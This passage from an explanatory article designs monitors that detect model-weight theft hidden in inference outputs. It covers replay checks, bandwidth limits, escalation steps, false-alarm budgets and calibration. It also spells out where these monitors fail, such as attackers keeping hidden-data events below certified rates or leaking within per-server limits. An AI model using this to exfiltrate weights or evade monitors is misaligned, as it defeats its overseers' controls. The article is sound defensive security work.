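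A bandwidth limit has no false-positive rate in the sense used for a warden, because it applies to all traffic, suspicious or not. It harms honest users only when it delays legitimate traffic. If a provider allowed 10 GB a day to leave through channels other than model answers, stealing a 1 TB model through them would take at least 100 days.

The answers are harder to limit, because the service in the running example has to send 1 TB of text a day. But a limit on each server can stop an attacker from producing extra text to carry more data. Suppose the service uses 10,000 servers that each normally send 100 MB a day. With a limit of 150 MB per server and a warden that restricts hidden data to 0.5% of the channel, one compromised server could leak at most 0.75 MB a day without being flagged.

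Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message that leaves an inference server must match an incoming request. An attacker on the server then can't send data until an accomplice sends a request, and the provider can count and limit those requests. Unmatched messages should be very rare in normal operation, so a provider could investigate each one.

Anthropic's use of bandwidth limits shows that a major developer considers slowing exfiltration worthwhile, but it is not evidence of how often a replay check would raise false alarms. Bandwidth limits also don't protect a 32-byte key, which fits in a single answer.

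### From a flag to an investigation

Rinberg and colleagues describe flags as "probabilistic indicators" and propose four responses of increasing severity. A provider can limit how much text a user or system may generate, ideally with identity checks so that an attacker can't evade the limit by opening more accounts. It can quarantine machines that repeatedly produce suspicious outputs and examine their code, settings and access logs. It can have people review the case and contact the users involved, who may have a legitimate explanation. If related alarms appear on separate systems, it can open a full security incident and look for a common user, chip or software version.

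Anthropic also uses several layers against harmful content. Its safeguards plan includes offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response as well as real-time classifiers.

Rinberg and colleagues don't say how much evidence each step needs. One approach is to compare the cost of acting on a false alarm, *c*, with the harm avoided by acting on a real one, *h*. If *P* is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when

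P / (1 − P) > c / h.

In the running example, after one flag from a warden with a 1% false-positive rate, the odds of exfiltration are about 1 to 10,000. Those odds may justify generating the answer again, which takes little compute, but they can't justify suspending a customer. The table applies this reasoning to each step.

| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
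| Regenerate the response | A short delay and some computing | One flag |
| Limit a user's output | Slower service for a customer | Many more flags than honest use would explain |
| Quarantine a server | Lost capacity and several hours of forensic work | An alarm from a test with a known limit on false alarms |
| Read conversations or contact a user | Loss of privacy and an implied accusation | Flags that follow one user across servers, after a check for faults |
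| Declare a security incident | Isolated systems, new keys and perhaps an interrupted service | Alarms on separate systems, or physical evidence such as altered code |

For the second row, suppose 5 million users each receive 100 responses a day and the warden flags 1% of honest responses. If the provider limited every user with at least five flags, it would wrongly limit about 17,000 people a day. Requiring ten flags would reduce this to about one person every three days. Both figures assume independent errors, but a user who mostly asks for poems may reach ten flags much more often than the average user.

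A flag also doesn't identify who is responsible. If flags increase on one server across many unrelated users, the server is the more likely problem, and limiting those users would punish innocent people. If one user's outputs are flagged on several servers, that user may be an accomplice or may just ask for unusual text. Quarantining a server may therefore require less certainty than contacting a user, especially if other servers can take over its work.

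#### Regenerating a flagged response

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a verifier could release a response only if it passes the check, and otherwise have the answer generated again. If the false-positive rate per response is *f* and attempts are independent, an honest answer takes 1/(1 − *f*) attempts on average.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a response takes 1.01 attempts on average, so regeneration adds very little computing. If the warden rejected every response with a mismatch, the average would be between 1.7 and 7.8 attempts, based on the four models that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested. The delay is a bigger drawback, because the warden has to replay every response before the user receives it. Users normally see an answer as the model writes it, and this check would hold back at least part of that text.

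The suspected server shouldn't produce the replacement, because it could keep trying until an altered answer passed. A trusted server could produce it instead. The provider should also record the original flag. Otherwise, a compromised server could keep making attempts without the provider gathering enough evidence to quarantine it.

Regeneration is the only step in the table that can stop a short secret before it leaves, provided that the warden flags the response.

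#### The privacy cost of review

A replay check requires the provider to store prompts and answers, but nobody has to read them. Privacy becomes a larger problem when people review flagged responses. At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewing all of them in the running example would expose about 5 million honest exchanges a day.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under a pseudonym for each user, calculated with a secret key that changes after a short period. The provider reviews a case more closely only when the count passes a fixed limit. Analysts can then look for unusual patterns without knowing whose account they are examining.

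If pseudonyms change every day, a patient attacker's count of suspicious tokens returns to zero each day. Changing them less often makes slow leaks easier to detect but lets analysts follow one person's activity for longer. A fixed limit on the count would flag heavy users more often than light ones. If 1% of tokens look suspicious in honest use, a user who receives 50,000 tokens will have about 500 suspicious ones, while a user who receives 5,000 will have about 50. A limit on the share of suspicious tokens would be fairer, with a wider margin for users who have received little text.

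### Many monitors at once

The e-process that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested limits each monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. If a provider runs a separate monitor on each of 10,000 servers, it should expect up to 100 false alarms over the monitors' lifetimes, and the chance of at least one could be close to 100%.

To hold the whole fleet to 1%, the provider can give each monitor a 10,000th of that allowance, or one in a million. Leaving calibration error aside, the alarm level then rises from 200 to a million. Because evidence grows exponentially, the delay during a steady attack increases by a factor of only

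ln(1,000,000) / ln(200) ≈ 2.6.

In one test of an attacker who knew the seed, the median alarm on Qwen3-32B came at response 85. A 2.6-fold delay would move it to about response 220. On a server that produces 50,000 responses a day, that alarm would come after about six minutes if the warden replayed every response.

The provider can also average the evidence from all 10,000 servers and raise an alarm when the average reaches 100. This gives the same 1% limit for the fleet. The evidence from a single compromised server still has to reach a million, but if 1,000 servers are compromised together, the evidence from each needs to reach only 1,000.

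Calibration error is harder to divide among so many monitors. Suppose each server has its own 125 calibration responses, none of which contains a given event. If one server has a 0.5% allowance for calibration error, the certified honest rate is 5.6%. If all 10,000 servers share that allowance, the certified rate rises to 12.3%, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide.

Identical servers can avoid this by sharing one large calibration set, since there is then only one chance for the calibration to fail. But a failure would affect all of them and could cause thousands of false alarms at once.

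### Choosing a threshold from start to finish

The following design for the running example assumes that its 10,000 servers are identical. The numbers are illustrative, and a provider would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Budget | 10 false alarms a year |
| Monitored unit | One server for one week |
| Audit rate | 10% of responses, chosen at random |
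| Calibration set | 10,000 honest responses |
| Alarm level | 52,000 |
| Recalibration | After any planned change, or 70 events in a weekly control sample |

The number of false alarms a security team can tolerate depends on what follows each alarm. Here the provider quarantines and examines a server after every alarm, and the security team decides that it can handle ten false alarms a year.

The server is a natural unit because the attacker controls it and the team can isolate it. The monitor restarts every week because a long honest history makes this e-process slow to react. At the rates in the earlier example, weekly restarts would cut the wait before the first bet from 73 days after an honest year to at most about 28 hours. Restarting also discards evidence, so the monitor would miss a leak that takes more than a week to detect.

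These two choices determine the alarm level. A year has 520,000 server-weeks, so a budget of ten false alarms a year allows each server-week a 1 in 52,000 chance of a false alarm, which sets the alarm level at 52,000. Cutting the budget to one false alarm a year would raise the level to 520,000 but lengthen the delay by only about a fifth.

For calibration, the provider collects 10,000 responses from a trusted server over a full week, so that they include busy and quiet hours. It uses separate honest responses to choose the events. Suppose one of the seven events occurs in 50 of the 10,000 responses, or 0.5%. The provider can then use Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method to certify that the event occurs in at most about 0.77% of honest responses.

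The audit rate determines how soon the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a theft on one server raises the event's rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. The monitor would need roughly 6,000 audited responses to reach the alarm level. At an audit rate of 10%, a server supplies 5,000 a day, so the alarm would come after about 29 hours. By then the server would have sent about 120 MB of text. Even if every byte carried stolen data, the attacker would have 0.012% of a 1 TB model. Replaying the audited responses would take about 1% to 3% as much computing as generating all the responses.

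This calculation assumes that the attacker has only one server. If all 10,000 were compromised, they would send 1.2 TB of text in the same 29 hours. The provider should therefore run another monitor on the combined traffic, which would receive 6,000 audited responses in about ten seconds. This monitor would need a small share of the false-alarm budget and would be more sensitive to harmless changes that affect every server.

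An attacker who keeps every event below its certified rate can avoid both monitors. In this example, the attacker could cause the event in at most about 0.27% of responses beyond the honest rate of 0.5%.

The provider should recalibrate before it deploys a new model, chip, serving program or set of sampling settings. To catch unplanned changes, it can keep a trusted server running under normal load and check 10,000 of its responses each week. At the original rate of 0.5%, about 50 would contain the event. Recalibrating whenever the count reaches 70 would lead to about one unnecessary recalibration every four years. If the true rate rises to 0.77%, each weekly check has about an 80% chance of reaching 70.

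The team can also use the trusted server to interpret alarms. If the event becomes more common on both the trusted and production servers, the likely cause is a change in software, load or prompts. If it becomes more common only in production, theft is more plausible. The team should never recalibrate on traffic from a server under suspicion.

Even this design would produce mostly false alarms. If one theft occurred every ten years and the warden caught it, there could be up to 100 false alarms for each real one. About 1% of alarms would be real, far below the half that Axelsson thought necessary. But the team would investigate less than one alarm a month. At $5,000 per investigation, the false alarms would cost $500,000 for every theft caught, probably much less than the weights of a leading model are worth.

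Real thefts are so rare that a team could become less careful even with so few alarms. Rinberg and colleagues recommend regular drills in which a team plays the attacker, so that the provider can check both whether the warden raises an alarm and whether people respond to it.
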